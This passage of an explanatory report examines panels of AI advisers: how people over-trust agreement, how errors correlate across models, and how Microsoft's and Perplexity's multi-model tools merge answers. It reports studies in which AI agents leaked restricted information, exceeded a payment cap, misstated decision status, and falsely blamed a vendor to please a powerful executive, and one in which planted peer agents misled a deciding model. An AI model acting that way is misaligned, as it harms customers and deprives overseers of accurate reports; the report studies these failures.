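At these rates, a routine second opinion improves accuracy only if the first adviser is right less than two-thirds of the time. If the first adviser is right 95 per cent of the time, a routine second opinion would reduce accuracy by about five percentage points. That figure is only illustrative, because people might well treat a much better adviser differently. But Lu and colleagues also conclude that a routine second opinion is more likely to do harm when the first adviser is more accurate. An organization might still accept the loss of accuracy where following a wrong recommendation is much worse than rejecting a right one.

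For individual reviews, the researchers found that a second opinion that disagreed with the model made people rely on the model less, whether or not the model was right, but one that agreed did not make them rely on it more.

In the second experiment, with 516 people, the researchers told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI model, when it was really the same human judgments relabelled. This isolated the effect of the label, which made little difference, but it can't show how people would respond to the different mistakes of a real second model.

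One group in that experiment, people who believed they had two models that usually agreed, resembles an organization with two good AI systems. Compared with people who had one model, they were not significantly less likely to follow wrong recommendations, but they rejected right ones more often and were less accurate. The experiment found no overall difference between the human and AI labels, so the result shouldn't be attributed to the "AI" label. It gives little reason to expect that adding a second system will help by itself.

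### Letting people ask

In the third experiment, Lu and colleagues showed participants the second opinion only if they clicked a button, and told them it came from another crowd worker. The researchers hoped that people would ask for it when they doubted the model, and so would see fewer misleading objections to correct recommendations.

Across all 336 participants, people with the button still rejected correct recommendations more often than people without it, and their over-reliance did not fall significantly. Most never pressed it. Only 31 people in the group whose second opinions usually agreed with the model asked for one at least once, as did 44 in the group whose second opinions usually disagreed.

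The researchers paired each of those 31 people, who had asked for second opinions, with a similar person who had no access to them. The 31 followed wrong recommendations 47 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for their pairs, without a significant rise in under-reliance. Their accuracy was 73 per cent against 69, which was not a significant difference. Among the 44 people whose second opinions usually disagreed with the model, over-reliance fell but under-reliance rose, as before.

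This is weak evidence for leaving the choice to the decision owner. People who asked for a second opinion had less education and less programming knowledge than people who did not. Pairing can correct for differences like these, but not for unmeasured ones, such as a general readiness to doubt a machine. The people who asked were also not very good at judging when to do so. Those whose second opinions mostly agreed with the model asked on 51 per cent of the reviews it got wrong and 47 per cent of those it got right.

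### Agreement that carries no information

In both studies, agreement was some evidence of being right. Unanimous panels of trees were more accurate than split ones, and Lu's crowd workers agreed with the model more often when it was correct. Trusting agreement was therefore reasonable up to a point, and neither study can separate the effect of agreement itself from a reasonable response to the information it carried.

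In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, three car experts had decided whether the asking price in each of 64 listings was reasonable or too high. The assessments of the photographs and the specifications agreed on half of the listings and conflicted on the rest. The combined advice was right three times in four in both halves, so people could not tell from agreement whether to follow it.

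The 240 participants each judged 16 car listings. Those who saw the separate assessments judged cars from the same pool as those who saw only the combined advice, so the difference between the two groups reflects the display and not how hard the cars were to price.

| Behaviour | Assessments agreed: hidden / shown | Assessments conflicted: hidden / shown |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correct advice | 70.8% / 80.0% | 68.8% / 69.4% |
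| Overrode wrong advice | 37.5% / 25.0% | 46.2% / 46.7% |

Seeing that the assessments agreed made people more likely to follow the advice, whether it was good or bad. This still raised their accuracy on those listings by 3.8 points, because the advice was usually right. If the advice had been right only half the time, the same change in behaviour would have lowered accuracy by nearly two points. Seeing that the assessments conflicted had almost no effect. Mishra and colleagues had predicted that separate assessments would help most when they conflicted.

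Across all listings, showing the assessments raised accuracy by 2.2 points, which was not significant. Participants who saw both the separate assessments and written explanations did best, at 66.9 per cent, but they would have scored 75 per cent by always following the combined advice. The figures for overriding wrong advice are less reliable than the others because they are based on only eight listings in each half.

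### Three answers from one adviser

GPT-5.1 produced all three assessments in this experiment. The researchers ran it once on the photographs, once on the specifications and once on everything together, so the combined advice was not a tally of the other two assessments. Those two looked like independent support for the combined advice, but if the model overestimated how well a particular make holds its value, that belief could influence all three. An organization that counts a display like this as three opinions is mistaken, because it contains one adviser's view of three sets of material.

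People seem to readily mistake agreement between dependent sources for independent confirmation. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, a 2025 experiment in which people saw repeated answers from a single model, one participant welcomed ten outputs for the same prompt as "a little bit more confirmation". Mishra and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment by Yousif, Aboody and Keil, in which people made this mistake even after learning that only independent support should count. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) points out that someone can easily set up many AI agents on the same data, so that the number of agents holding an opinion has nothing to do with its accuracy. A supplier could use this method to make a weak recommendation look well supported at almost no cost.

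Separate calls can still be useful. An assessment based only on photographs might mention rust that the combined answer left out. The decision owner should then treat that mention as a reason to inspect the car, not as a vote.

### Why disagreement had different effects

Disagreement made Lu's participants reject the AI model's advice and made Tsuchiya and Baba's participants less willing to follow the majority, but it did not sway Mishra's participants. The experiments differ in too many ways to be certain why their results differ.

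The most likely reason is that Mishra's system appeared to have settled the conflict already. Participants saw its overall advice alongside the two assessments, and could reasonably assume that the advice took both into account. Lu's participants saw two opposing opinions with no overall advice that chose between them. Tsuchiya and Baba's panels had a majority, but no adviser claimed to have considered the others' views.

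The conflict may also have meant little to car buyers. The display did not tell them that disagreement could be a warning, and each written explanation covered only the photographs or only the specifications, without saying why the two led to different assessments. The photograph assessments also tended to judge the price reasonable, so participants may have stopped paying attention when one of them differed. The researchers did not record whether people looked at the separate assessments.

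Some of the contrast may come from how the researchers measured the effect. Lu and Mishra compared people who saw the extra opinions with people who did not. Tsuchiya and Baba compared unanimous cases with split ones, which may differ in other ways. Mishra's results give a reason to suspect this, because even participants who could not see the conflict overrode wrong advice more often on conflicting listings (46.2 per cent) than on agreeing ones (37.5 per cent), though this difference too rests on a handful of cars.

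However, case difficulty probably doesn't explain all of Tsuchiya and Baba's result. On income, participants were initially less confident when the advisers were split than when they were unanimous, which should have made them easier to persuade, but they switched less often in the split cases.

Agreement increased reliance in the other two studies but not in Lu's. Lu's participants saw objections to the model on at least a fifth of the reviews, even in the group that saw the fewest, and this may have lowered their overall trust in the model. That would also explain why they followed wrong recommendations less often even when the second opinion agreed with those recommendations.

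### The order and form of advice

Tsuchiya and Baba collected a first answer before showing any advice. An organization might copy this as a safeguard, and anyone reviewing a decision later could then see whether the advice changed it. But the people who abandoned four out of five correct answers on income had all given an answer before seeing the advice. None of the three studies compared answering first with seeing the advice first, so they can't show that answering first protects anyone's judgment.

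When people see advisers' answers one at a time, each repetition can feel like fresh support. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) compared groups of AI agents in which a majority agreed, a minority dissented or agreement gradually spread. It reports that spreading agreement can inflate people's confidence, and that agreement affected judgments of fact more clearly than preferences. It recommends prompting people to check independently before they settle on an answer. Showing all the answers together would at least avoid the impression of a growing consensus, but Tsuchiya and Baba also recommend drawing attention to the minority view and arranging the reasons so that people can compare them.

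Their results also favour starting with three advisers and adding more only if someone has measured a benefit. If five advisers split three to two, the decision owner needs to know which fact or assumption they disagree about, and announcing the majority is unlikely to help.

Lu's results are a reason not to attach a second opinion to every routine case when the first adviser is already very accurate. Waiting for people to ask for one is a weak alternative, because most participants didn't ask. Lu and colleagues suggest that the system could instead offer a second opinion when the first model reports low confidence, which would work only if that model is wrong more often when its confidence is low. They also recommend giving the reasons behind a second opinion, so that people can assess more than the fact that it differs from the first.

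*Dissenting Explanations* (2023) tested whether an argument against an AI prediction would reduce over-reliance on it. Mishra and colleagues report that, in the same work, adding each model's reasons to a simple notice of disagreement could increase over-reliance. They would prefer a single explanation of why the assessments conflict to a separate argument for each one.

Mishra and colleagues also suggest showing a system's separate assessments only when they conflict, if conflict turns out to predict mistakes. This would remove the visible agreement that made people more compliant. The benefit might not last, because regular users would soon learn that the assessments agree when none appear.

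*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) advises clinicians not to count repeated agreement among the agents in a medical AI system as a second opinion. A later agent adds assurance only if it goes back to the source material and contributes something, such as new evidence or a challenge to an unsupported claim. If agents contradict each other, the clinician should see the conflict and treat the matter as unresolved.

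The same advice could apply to the footbridge engineer's screen. It would first show the disputed bearing and the page of the inspection report that describes the corrosion. It would show the two-to-one count in favour of keeping the bridge open only after the engineer had read that page.

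## How often models from different companies make the same mistake

The panel experiments found that people readily trust agreement among AI advisers, so an organization needs to know how often its advisers make the same mistake. Buying them from different companies reduces these shared mistakes less than one might hope.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. The leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face supplied 349 open models and 12,032 questions. Stanford University's HELM supplied 71 models, many of them commercial, and 14,042 questions.

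Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On HELM, the average was 60 per cent. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched 33 per cent of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had nine wrong options, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

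Two models' wrong answers matched more often when the models came from the same company, by about 7 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2 on HELM. They also matched more often when the models shared an underlying design, were similar in size, or were both more accurate. The pattern for accuracy held even across companies, which is a problem for anyone buying a panel of models. Part of the reason may be that some wrong answers are nearly right, and more accurate models are more likely to choose them.

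The researchers also simulated a hiring market in which 20 models rated 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, 0.3 per cent (0.75 to the power of 20) would have received no interview. When the firms used a range of models, about 20 per cent received none, though some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job.

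In a further simulation, each firm hired one person. Firms hired fewer of the best applicants when they all used the same model. They did best with the latest model from each of five companies. Those models were more correlated with one another than a random selection, but for these firms, their accuracy mattered more than variety.

### Errors in forecasts

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro how likely each of 568 events was. The events came from the forecasting site Metaculus, and their outcomes were already known. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A correlation of 0 between two models' errors would mean they were unrelated, and 1 would mean they rose and fell in exact step. The correlations were 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for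 Claude and Gemini.

The models may have learned some outcomes in training, since the questions were settled between 2019 and 2025. Spiro flagged 154 questions, or 27 per cent, on which all three models were right and more than 95 per cent confident. Without them the average correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.77 for the full set. This only partly addresses the concern, because the filter misses questions whose outcome just one or two models had seen.

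A more serious problem is that all three errors on a question are measured against the same outcome. Suppose three forecasters predict coin tosses and each says 50 per cent, give or take 10 points of independent noise. Their errors correlate at about 0.96 even though they share no misconception, because none of them can foresee the toss. Some of the 0.77 correlation Spiro reports must likewise reflect unpredictable events. Spiro contrasts it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from earlier research, not from these 568 questions.

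### How many independent advisers a panel is worth

Correlation limits what an organization gains by averaging its advisers' estimates. Suppose that *n* advisers make errors with the same variance, σ², and that every pair of errors correlates at ρ. The variance of their total error is nσ², from the advisers individually, plus ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

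variance of the average error = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] ÷ n

With *m* independent advisers it would be σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent advisers that would do as well:

effective number of advisers = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For three advisers with a correlation of 0.78, the effective number is 3 ÷ 2.56, or about 1.2. (Spiro's paper gives 1.3 for the same three models, slightly more than the formula yields.) Adding more advisers with the same correlation cannot raise the effective number above 1 ÷ 0.78, or about 1.3.

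| Correlation between errors | 3 advisers | 5 advisers | 9 advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 0.78 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) applied the formula to rough estimates of unknown quantities. Errors from different models correlated at 0.59, so 30 answers from different models were worth about 1.65 independent ones. Errors in repeated answers from a single model correlated at 0.91, so 30 of those were worth about 1.1.

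The formula describes only how much averaging steadies an estimate and doesn't account for bias that all the advisers share. Spiro's three models overestimated the probability of events by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their estimates would leave an overestimate of about 11 points. The formula also doesn't account for the reasons an adviser gives. A third adviser that adds only as much to an average as 0.1 of an independent adviser could still be the only one to mention a corroded bearing.

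### When two advisers give the same yes or no

Many official decisions are yes or no, and there the useful figure is how often an agreed answer is wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for two advisers with error rates p₁ and p₂:

chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two advisers are each wrong on 10 per cent of 1,000 cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 10 cases and both are right on 810. They agree on 820 cases and are wrong on about 1.2 per cent of those (10 ÷ 820).

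If two advisers are each wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors correlate at 0.5, the chance that both are wrong is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055. In 1,000 yes-or-no cases, both would be wrong on 55 and right on 855. They would agree on 910 cases, and about 6 per cent of those answers would be wrong. This is lower than a single adviser's 10 per cent error rate, but the improvement is much smaller than it would be if their errors were independent.

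When errors are correlated, disagreement between the advisers also reveals fewer of them. The first adviser makes 100 errors in either scenario. The second disagrees on 90 of them when errors are independent, but on only 45 when the correlation is 0.5. An office that reviews only disagreements would miss the other 55. It would also have half as many disagreements to review, which staff could mistake for an improvement.

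More accurate advisers can help more than less similar ones. Halving the correlation in this example, from 0.5 to 0.25, would lower the share of agreed answers that are wrong from 6 to 3.8 per cent. Halving both error rates instead would lower it to 2.8 per cent. Gorbett and colleagues also found that using less similar models had a limited benefit when they read models' judgments from their internal activity instead of their written answers. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another way of reading the same activity, that share rose slightly.

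### Newer models

The models that Kim and Spiro tested are much weaker than today's. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.46 on a mix of standard tests and 0.38 on a harder one. Both averages were almost the same when Chen compared only models from different families. If two advisers each had a 10 per cent error rate, correlations of this size would make them wrong about 5 or 6 per cent of the time when they agreed.

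Chen then gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, now including GPT-5.5. All of them failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent. A calculation from the correlations between pairs of models had predicted 2.3 per cent. Pairwise figures can understate the risk for a large panel because there are some problems that every model gets wrong. But the models may have given different wrong answers, in which case a decision owner would at least see the disagreement.

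Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven companies on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The models' errors correlated at 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent for independent judges. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, but even when at least 80 per cent of the people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

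Claude and Gemini were the most correlated of Kohli's 36 pairs, at 0.60. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found them nearly independent on its 62 tasks, at 0.12, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models' judgments with people's, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to succeed and fail on the same experiments. The tasks and versions differ, so no single figure describes these two companies' models. An organization would have to measure the correlation on its own past cases.

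### How much correlation is too much

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) criticize such measurements in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They argue that claims of excessive agreement depend on how much agreement one expected. Nikhil Garg also worked on the 2025 leaderboard study.

The leaderboard study compared models with a baseline of random choices among the wrong answers. But when some questions are harder than others, models will fail together on the hard ones even if nothing else connects them. Jo and colleagues reanalysed the same two leaderboards with a statistical model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the AI's ability and the question's difficulty. The excess correlation shrank sharply, and for some pairs of AI models it became slightly negative.

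Adjusting for question difficulty can hide shared mistakes, because the researchers had to infer difficulty from the models' answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard, and the results will not show it. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this with OpenAI's models, which seemed uncorrelated when analysed alone. As the researchers added other companies' models, some of the questions stopped looking uniformly hard, and the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. The paper also proves that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

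The evidence supports a narrower claim than the original one. In the Hugging Face data, the models formed two clusters that matched who had built them and from what, rather than which subjects they were good at. Jo and colleagues conclude that these models really do share some behaviour. For HELM, which has more of the commercial models that organizations buy, they could not tell whether the models were independent or all too alike for the test to work.

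Kohli's experiment measured difficulty by how much people disagreed rather than by how often models failed. Difficulty measured this way explained only about 7 per cent of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent judges, or 13.5 per cent with a finer scale. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the whole correlation, although this measure may miss sentences that are hard for models but easy for people.

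If two advisers' errors correlate at 0.5, about 6 per cent of the answers they agree on are wrong, whether the cause is similar training or hard cases. But the cause affects which remedy a decision owner should choose, since replacing one adviser with one from another company won't help much if the cases are hard.

### Making advisers more independent

The strongest case is for giving advisers different evidence. In the footbridge example, a mistyped load figure misled all three advisers because they had all read the same inspection report. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) documents the same weakness at scale. Four models looked for numerical limits in the loan terms that companies disclose in their annual filings, and all four read the same passages, which keyword rules had selected. Of the filings in which all four found no limit, about 5 per cent contained one.

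Gun sampled 16 of these misses. Each resulted from a rule that all four models shared, such as which passages they read or which clauses the prompt asked for. The models did not overlook a clause in front of them in any of the 16. The answers counted as correct came from other AI models that read the filings in full, so the 5 per cent is an estimate.

This shows the harm of shared evidence but doesn't test whether different evidence would help. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which giving AI agents different pieces of evidence avoided herding. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold prove in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) that retraining on the same data cannot in general remove errors caused by gaps in those data, but that independent data can. An organization can't choose what a commercial model learned from, but it can give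 one adviser the inspection report and another the original measurements, as long as each has enough material to answer well.

Researchers have also tested choosing AI models that differ from one another. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared how 38 models wrote by measuring how well a file-compression program could shrink their responses together. Responses that compress well together share more structure. Panels of five models chosen to differ on this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable panels.

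*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing Grok 4 weakened the best team of forecasting models more than removing any other model. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own but was less like the others. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were almost interchangeable. The models' training data predated all 113 questions, which avoids much of Spiro's leakage problem, but the paper gives no margins of error.

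Variety is a poor reason to add a weak model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best model alone scored 90.5. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, so when the majority was wrong, a dissenting model often had the correct answer. Some of those correct answers were probably luck, given that many models and only a few options. Chen found that mixing models of similar quality beat repeated answers from the best one by about 3 percentage points.

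The effect of giving each model its own prompt is mostly untested. Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the options and made the models' answers more random, but none of these changes made the panel noticeably more independent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. All nine judges received the same prompt each time, so these results don't show what would happen if each had its own. Gun's results are a reason to try separate prompts, since a clause missing from one person's prompt might appear in another's.

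Gorbett and colleagues tested a more specific use of prompts, putting a claim and its opposite to each adviser separately. If both advisers accept that 61 is larger than 72 and also that it is smaller, they certainly share an error, and people can tell this without knowing the right answer. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the method caught between 30 and 78 per cent of shared errors in written answers. It can't catch advisers that answer both prompts wrongly but consistently.

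Keeping advisers from seeing each other's answers is sensible, but it isn't enough to make their errors independent. The models in Kim's, Spiro's and Kohli's studies answered separately, and their errors were still correlated. None of these studies compared models that answered separately with models that saw each other's answers. The forecasting survey reports that discussion improved accuracy in groups of different models but not in groups of copies of one model, so a permanent ban on discussion could be a mistake. An organization could save each adviser's first answer before letting any of them see the others'.

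A check that doesn't rely on a language model can expose errors that all the advisers share. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) had three models classify students' difficulties in mathematics tutoring sessions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the models scored about 0.77 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the classifications that human raters had settled on. The models would have looked more reliable than they were if they had been compared only with one another. The human classifications are open to doubt too, because the two raters had agreed with each other less than the models did.

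People also make correlated errors. Kohli estimates that ten human judges are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which is higher than the estimate for the AI panel.

Whoever checks the answers should include some cases where all the advisers agreed, because reviewing only disagreements would have missed every one of Gun's shared omissions. If 5 per cent of agreed answers are wrong, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one wrong answer.

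## Tools that merge several models' answers into one report

Many decision owners don't have time to read several full answers to every question. Microsoft and Perplexity offer tools in which an extra model either revises another model's draft or compares finished answers. The method a firm uses affects whether the decision owner learns that the models disagreed.

### Critique and Council

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, includes an agent called Researcher that searches the web and a firm's files and writes long reports. On 30 March 2026, Microsoft announced two ways for Researcher to use more than one model (gauravanand, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, 2026).

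In Critique, OpenAI's GPT writes a draft and Anthropic's Claude revises it before the user receives it. Claude checks for weak sources, gaps in the answer and important claims without a citation. Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the grader. Critique scored 3.33 points higher than Researcher using one model for breadth and depth, and 2.58 higher for factual accuracy. The revision probably improves the report, but the test doesn't show whether readers can tell what Claude changed.

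In Microsoft's Council, GPT and Claude each write a full report on the same question at the same time. A judge model then adds a summary of where the reports agree, where they differ and what only one of them contains. Users can still read both full reports next to the summary.

Microsoft released Council and Critique through Frontier, its early-access programme. It later moved Council's planned general release from July to December 2026 (roadmap entry *RM553213*, 2026). It also plans to release Critique generally in December 2026 (roadmap entry *RM558538*, 2026).

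In *MC1265765* (2026), Microsoft told administrators that Critique and Council both come on when they enable Anthropic's models and that neither has its own switch. An administrator who wants staff to see two separate reports therefore can't turn off Critique and keep Council. The notice describes Critique as something the user selects, but according to both Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* and the March announcement, it is the default once Anthropic's models are on. Someone who never opens the menu may well receive a revised report without having chosen one.

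### Perplexity's Model Council

Perplexity, an AI search company, launched its Model Council in February 2026. Three models answer the user's question separately, then a synthesizer compares the answers, resolves conflicts and writes one consolidated answer. Gend's *Perplexity Model Council*, a company blog post, describes a table of agreements, disagreements and unique points, from which the user can open each model's full answer. AINews reported that the choice of models at launch included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0, and that only subscribers to Perplexity's Max plan could use the feature.

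| | Critique | Microsoft's Council | Perplexity's Model Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does what | GPT drafts, Claude revises | GPT and Claude write separately, a judge model compares | Three models answer separately, a synthesizer combines |
| What the user reads first | The revised report | Probably the summary, which Microsoft calls a "cover letter" | The comparison table and combined answer |
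| What remains available | The revised report | Both full reports and the summary | All three answers and the synthesis |
| What an administrator controls | Whether staff can use Anthropic's models | The same setting | To be confirmed with Perplexity |
| Whether the firm keeps a record | Unclear | Unclear | To be confirmed with Perplexity |

The two councils differ most in how they handle conflicts between models' answers. Both point out the conflicts, but Microsoft's judge model leaves the user to choose, while Perplexity's synthesizer also settles them. Thomson Reuters argues in a blog post on AI advice for executives that such systems should preserve disagreement instead of delivering a consensus. That seems right for a decision that somebody has to defend later.

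### Whether a record remains

Microsoft's published rules leave it unclear whether a firm could find a Council report a year later. Microsoft stores Copilot prompts and responses in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, which compliance staff can search. With the right retention policy, the text survives even if the user deletes the chat. But Microsoft states in its Researcher FAQ that administrators and compliance officers can't review Researcher's prompts and outputs by default. The FAQ doesn't mention Critique or Council, so it may be out of date.

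The audit log records who took part in a Copilot interaction and when, but not the text (davidrobbins, 2026, *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery*).

To test whether compliance staff can retrieve these records, a firm can have one person run a Council query and a colleague in compliance look for both reports and the summary. Until the colleague can retrieve all three, the user should save them in the case file.

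A dissent record is a lasting note of who or what disagreed, on what grounds, and why the decision owner decided otherwise. Even a complete archive of outputs would lack the decision owner's reasons. The archive might contain Claude's warning about the footbridge, but the engineer would still have to record why they kept the bridge open.

### What a revised draft hides

Suppose GPT's draft recommends closing the footbridge because of the corroded bearing, citing only a technician's handwritten note. Claude, looking for well-sourced claims, judges the note too weak, removes the point and changes the recommendation to keeping the bridge open. The engineer receives a tidy, well-cited report with no sign that the two models reached opposite conclusions.

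A correct revision can also hide useful information. If Claude removes an invented citation, the report improves, but the engineer doesn't learn that the draft contained one, which would have been a good reason to check the other citations.

Microsoft's help page for Critique describes no way to open the first draft or list Claude's changes. People can choose GPT alone in the Researcher menu, but this produces a new report, which may differ from the draft that Claude revised.

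Parallel answers would have shown the engineer the conflict over the bearing, although people don't always respond sensibly to disagreement. A sequential check could keep most of that benefit if the tool saved the original draft and required the reviewer to list each conclusion it changed and why. For routine work where nobody will ask how the report was produced, Critique may be the better choice as it stands.

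### Deciding what counts as a disagreement

Microsoft says Council's judge model will highlight where the reports "meaningfully agree or diverge", including differences in magnitude, framing and interpretation. The judge model therefore determines which differences are meaningful.

Suppose both reports recommend keeping the bridge open and inspecting the bearing again, but one suggests inspecting it within a month and the other within a year. A synthesizer could list this as agreement, since the recommended action is the same, or as disagreement about how serious the corrosion is. Neither summary would be false, but only the second would prompt the engineer to ask why one adviser recommends the earlier inspection.

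Listing every difference between two long reports would make a serious one hard to find among dozens of trivial ones. Which differences are serious also depends on the reader. A difference in the inspection date matters to the engineer but not to a press officer who needs to know whether the bridge is open.

The decision owner can therefore judge better than the tool's designer which differences matter. Before running the models, the engineer could ask the synthesizer to report any difference in the recommended action, its deadline, the load figure or the condition of a structural part. This won't catch a difference nobody thought of, which is one reason to keep the full reports and occasionally read them.

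A synthesizer that also resolves conflicts can make a further mistake by siding with the wrong adviser.

### One agent that weighs five others

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested a model acting as a "representative" agent, which had to give a final answer after receiving answers and reasons from five other agents. Each question had one correct answer, and the questions covered academic subjects, social stereotypes and the choice of software tools. The researchers secretly told anywhere from zero to five of the other agents to argue for a wrong answer.

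With five honest peers, the representative did about as well as it did alone, or slightly better. Most models also stayed accurate when one or two peers argued for a wrong answer, but accuracy fell sharply once three did. When all five did, Google's Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10 per cent of the time.

That collapse shows that a synthesizer can't be relied on to adopt a correct minority's answer, even when it can answer correctly alone. The result is less damning than it looks, though, because a majority vote would also fail if three of five advisers gave the same wrong answer, and the representative had no warning that some of its peers were lying.

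The results for argument length are more worrying, because they involved only one misleading peer. When that peer's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs, the accuracy of a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, fell by 3 to 4 percentage points on the questions about stereotypes. The larger Qwen2.5 14B lost about 10 points on the versions of those questions that contained enough information to answer. Longer arguments may also have contained more apparent evidence, so length alone may not be the cause. Style also affected at least the larger model. On ambiguous questions, appeals to credibility, logic or emotion from three misleading peers lowered its accuracy by up to 7 points more than neutral arguments did.

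Most of these models were small and all are well behind today's, though the researchers found a similar weakness when they used a reasoning model as the representative. The researchers also added the liars deliberately, whereas AI advisers in an office are more likely to be wrong by accident and may then argue less single-mindedly. Perplexity's synthesizer resembles the representative more closely than Microsoft's judge model does, which doesn't have to choose a winner.

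An organization can still take the simple precaution of asking every adviser for an answer of the same length and format before a synthesizer reads them. Weak evidence also supports choosing a synthesizer from a different model family than the advisers. On several tasks, misleading peers did more damage to a Qwen representative when they ran Qwen2.5 14B than when they ran GPT-4o.

### Ten models in a simulated office

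Mistakes can also enter when agents pass information along, even when no one is trying to mislead them. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a project by Microsoft and two universities, simulated five office workflows. In each, AI agents had different roles, and the researchers could check whether the agents had followed an organizational rule. They ran each workflow with ten models, including GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3.

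| Workflow | What went wrong | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Compensating a customer | Payments by several agents together exceeded a shared cap | 47 of 60 |
| Finding the cause of an incident | The agent publicly blamed a vendor after a powerful executive did so | 24 of 120 |
| Agreeing a discount | The final email gave the customer the wrong decision status | 38 of 150 |
| Requesting staff information | Restricted information reached someone not entitled to it | 70 of 90 |
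| Reviewing a contract | The task bypassed the reviewer who had the necessary policy evidence | 149 of 240 |

The researchers designed these workflows to make failures possible and visible, so the failure rates don't predict how often real offices would have the same problems. The way the failures developed is more informative.

In one run of the discount workflow, a finance manager said in a meeting that they were personally inclined to support an 18 per cent discount, which the pricing committee had not approved. An agent's summary left out that limitation, the customer database then showed the request as reviewed, and the final email told the customer that the discount was approved, although no single step was a large distortion.

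Across the 150 runs, only 3 of the 146 first summaries of the deal were wrong about whether anyone had made a decision, but 137 misstated epistemic status, which broadly means how firm or tentative a statement was. By the time the information reached the database, the decision status was wrong in 43 of 150 entries. This is a bad sign for synthesizers, because "probably safe, but I could not see the bearing" is the sort of statement that a short summary turns into "safe". Wrong information appeared during a handoff in 96 runs, but in 60 of those, later steps in the workflow stopped it before it reached the customer.

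### When an executive names the culprit

In the incident workflow, someone blamed an outside vendor for a failure whose real cause was internal. An AI reviewer could open the evidence and then had to publish a finding. The reviewer falsely blamed the vendor in 1.7 per cent of runs when the claim came from an intern, and in 20 per cent when it came from a vice president with power over the reviewer. It also opened fewer evidence records when the claim came from the vice president.

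The models varied widely around the average. Four of the ten never falsely blamed the vendor for the vice president, while Grok 4.20 did so in two-thirds of its runs.

A smaller experiment with 48 runs tested the effects of the executive's title and power separately. Power over the reviewer raised the rate of wrong findings by 25 percentage points, while the title alone lowered it by about 8. The effect of power narrowly missed statistical significance, so this is only weak evidence. An organization can easily act on it by leaving out of its prompts who is asking and which answer they hope for.

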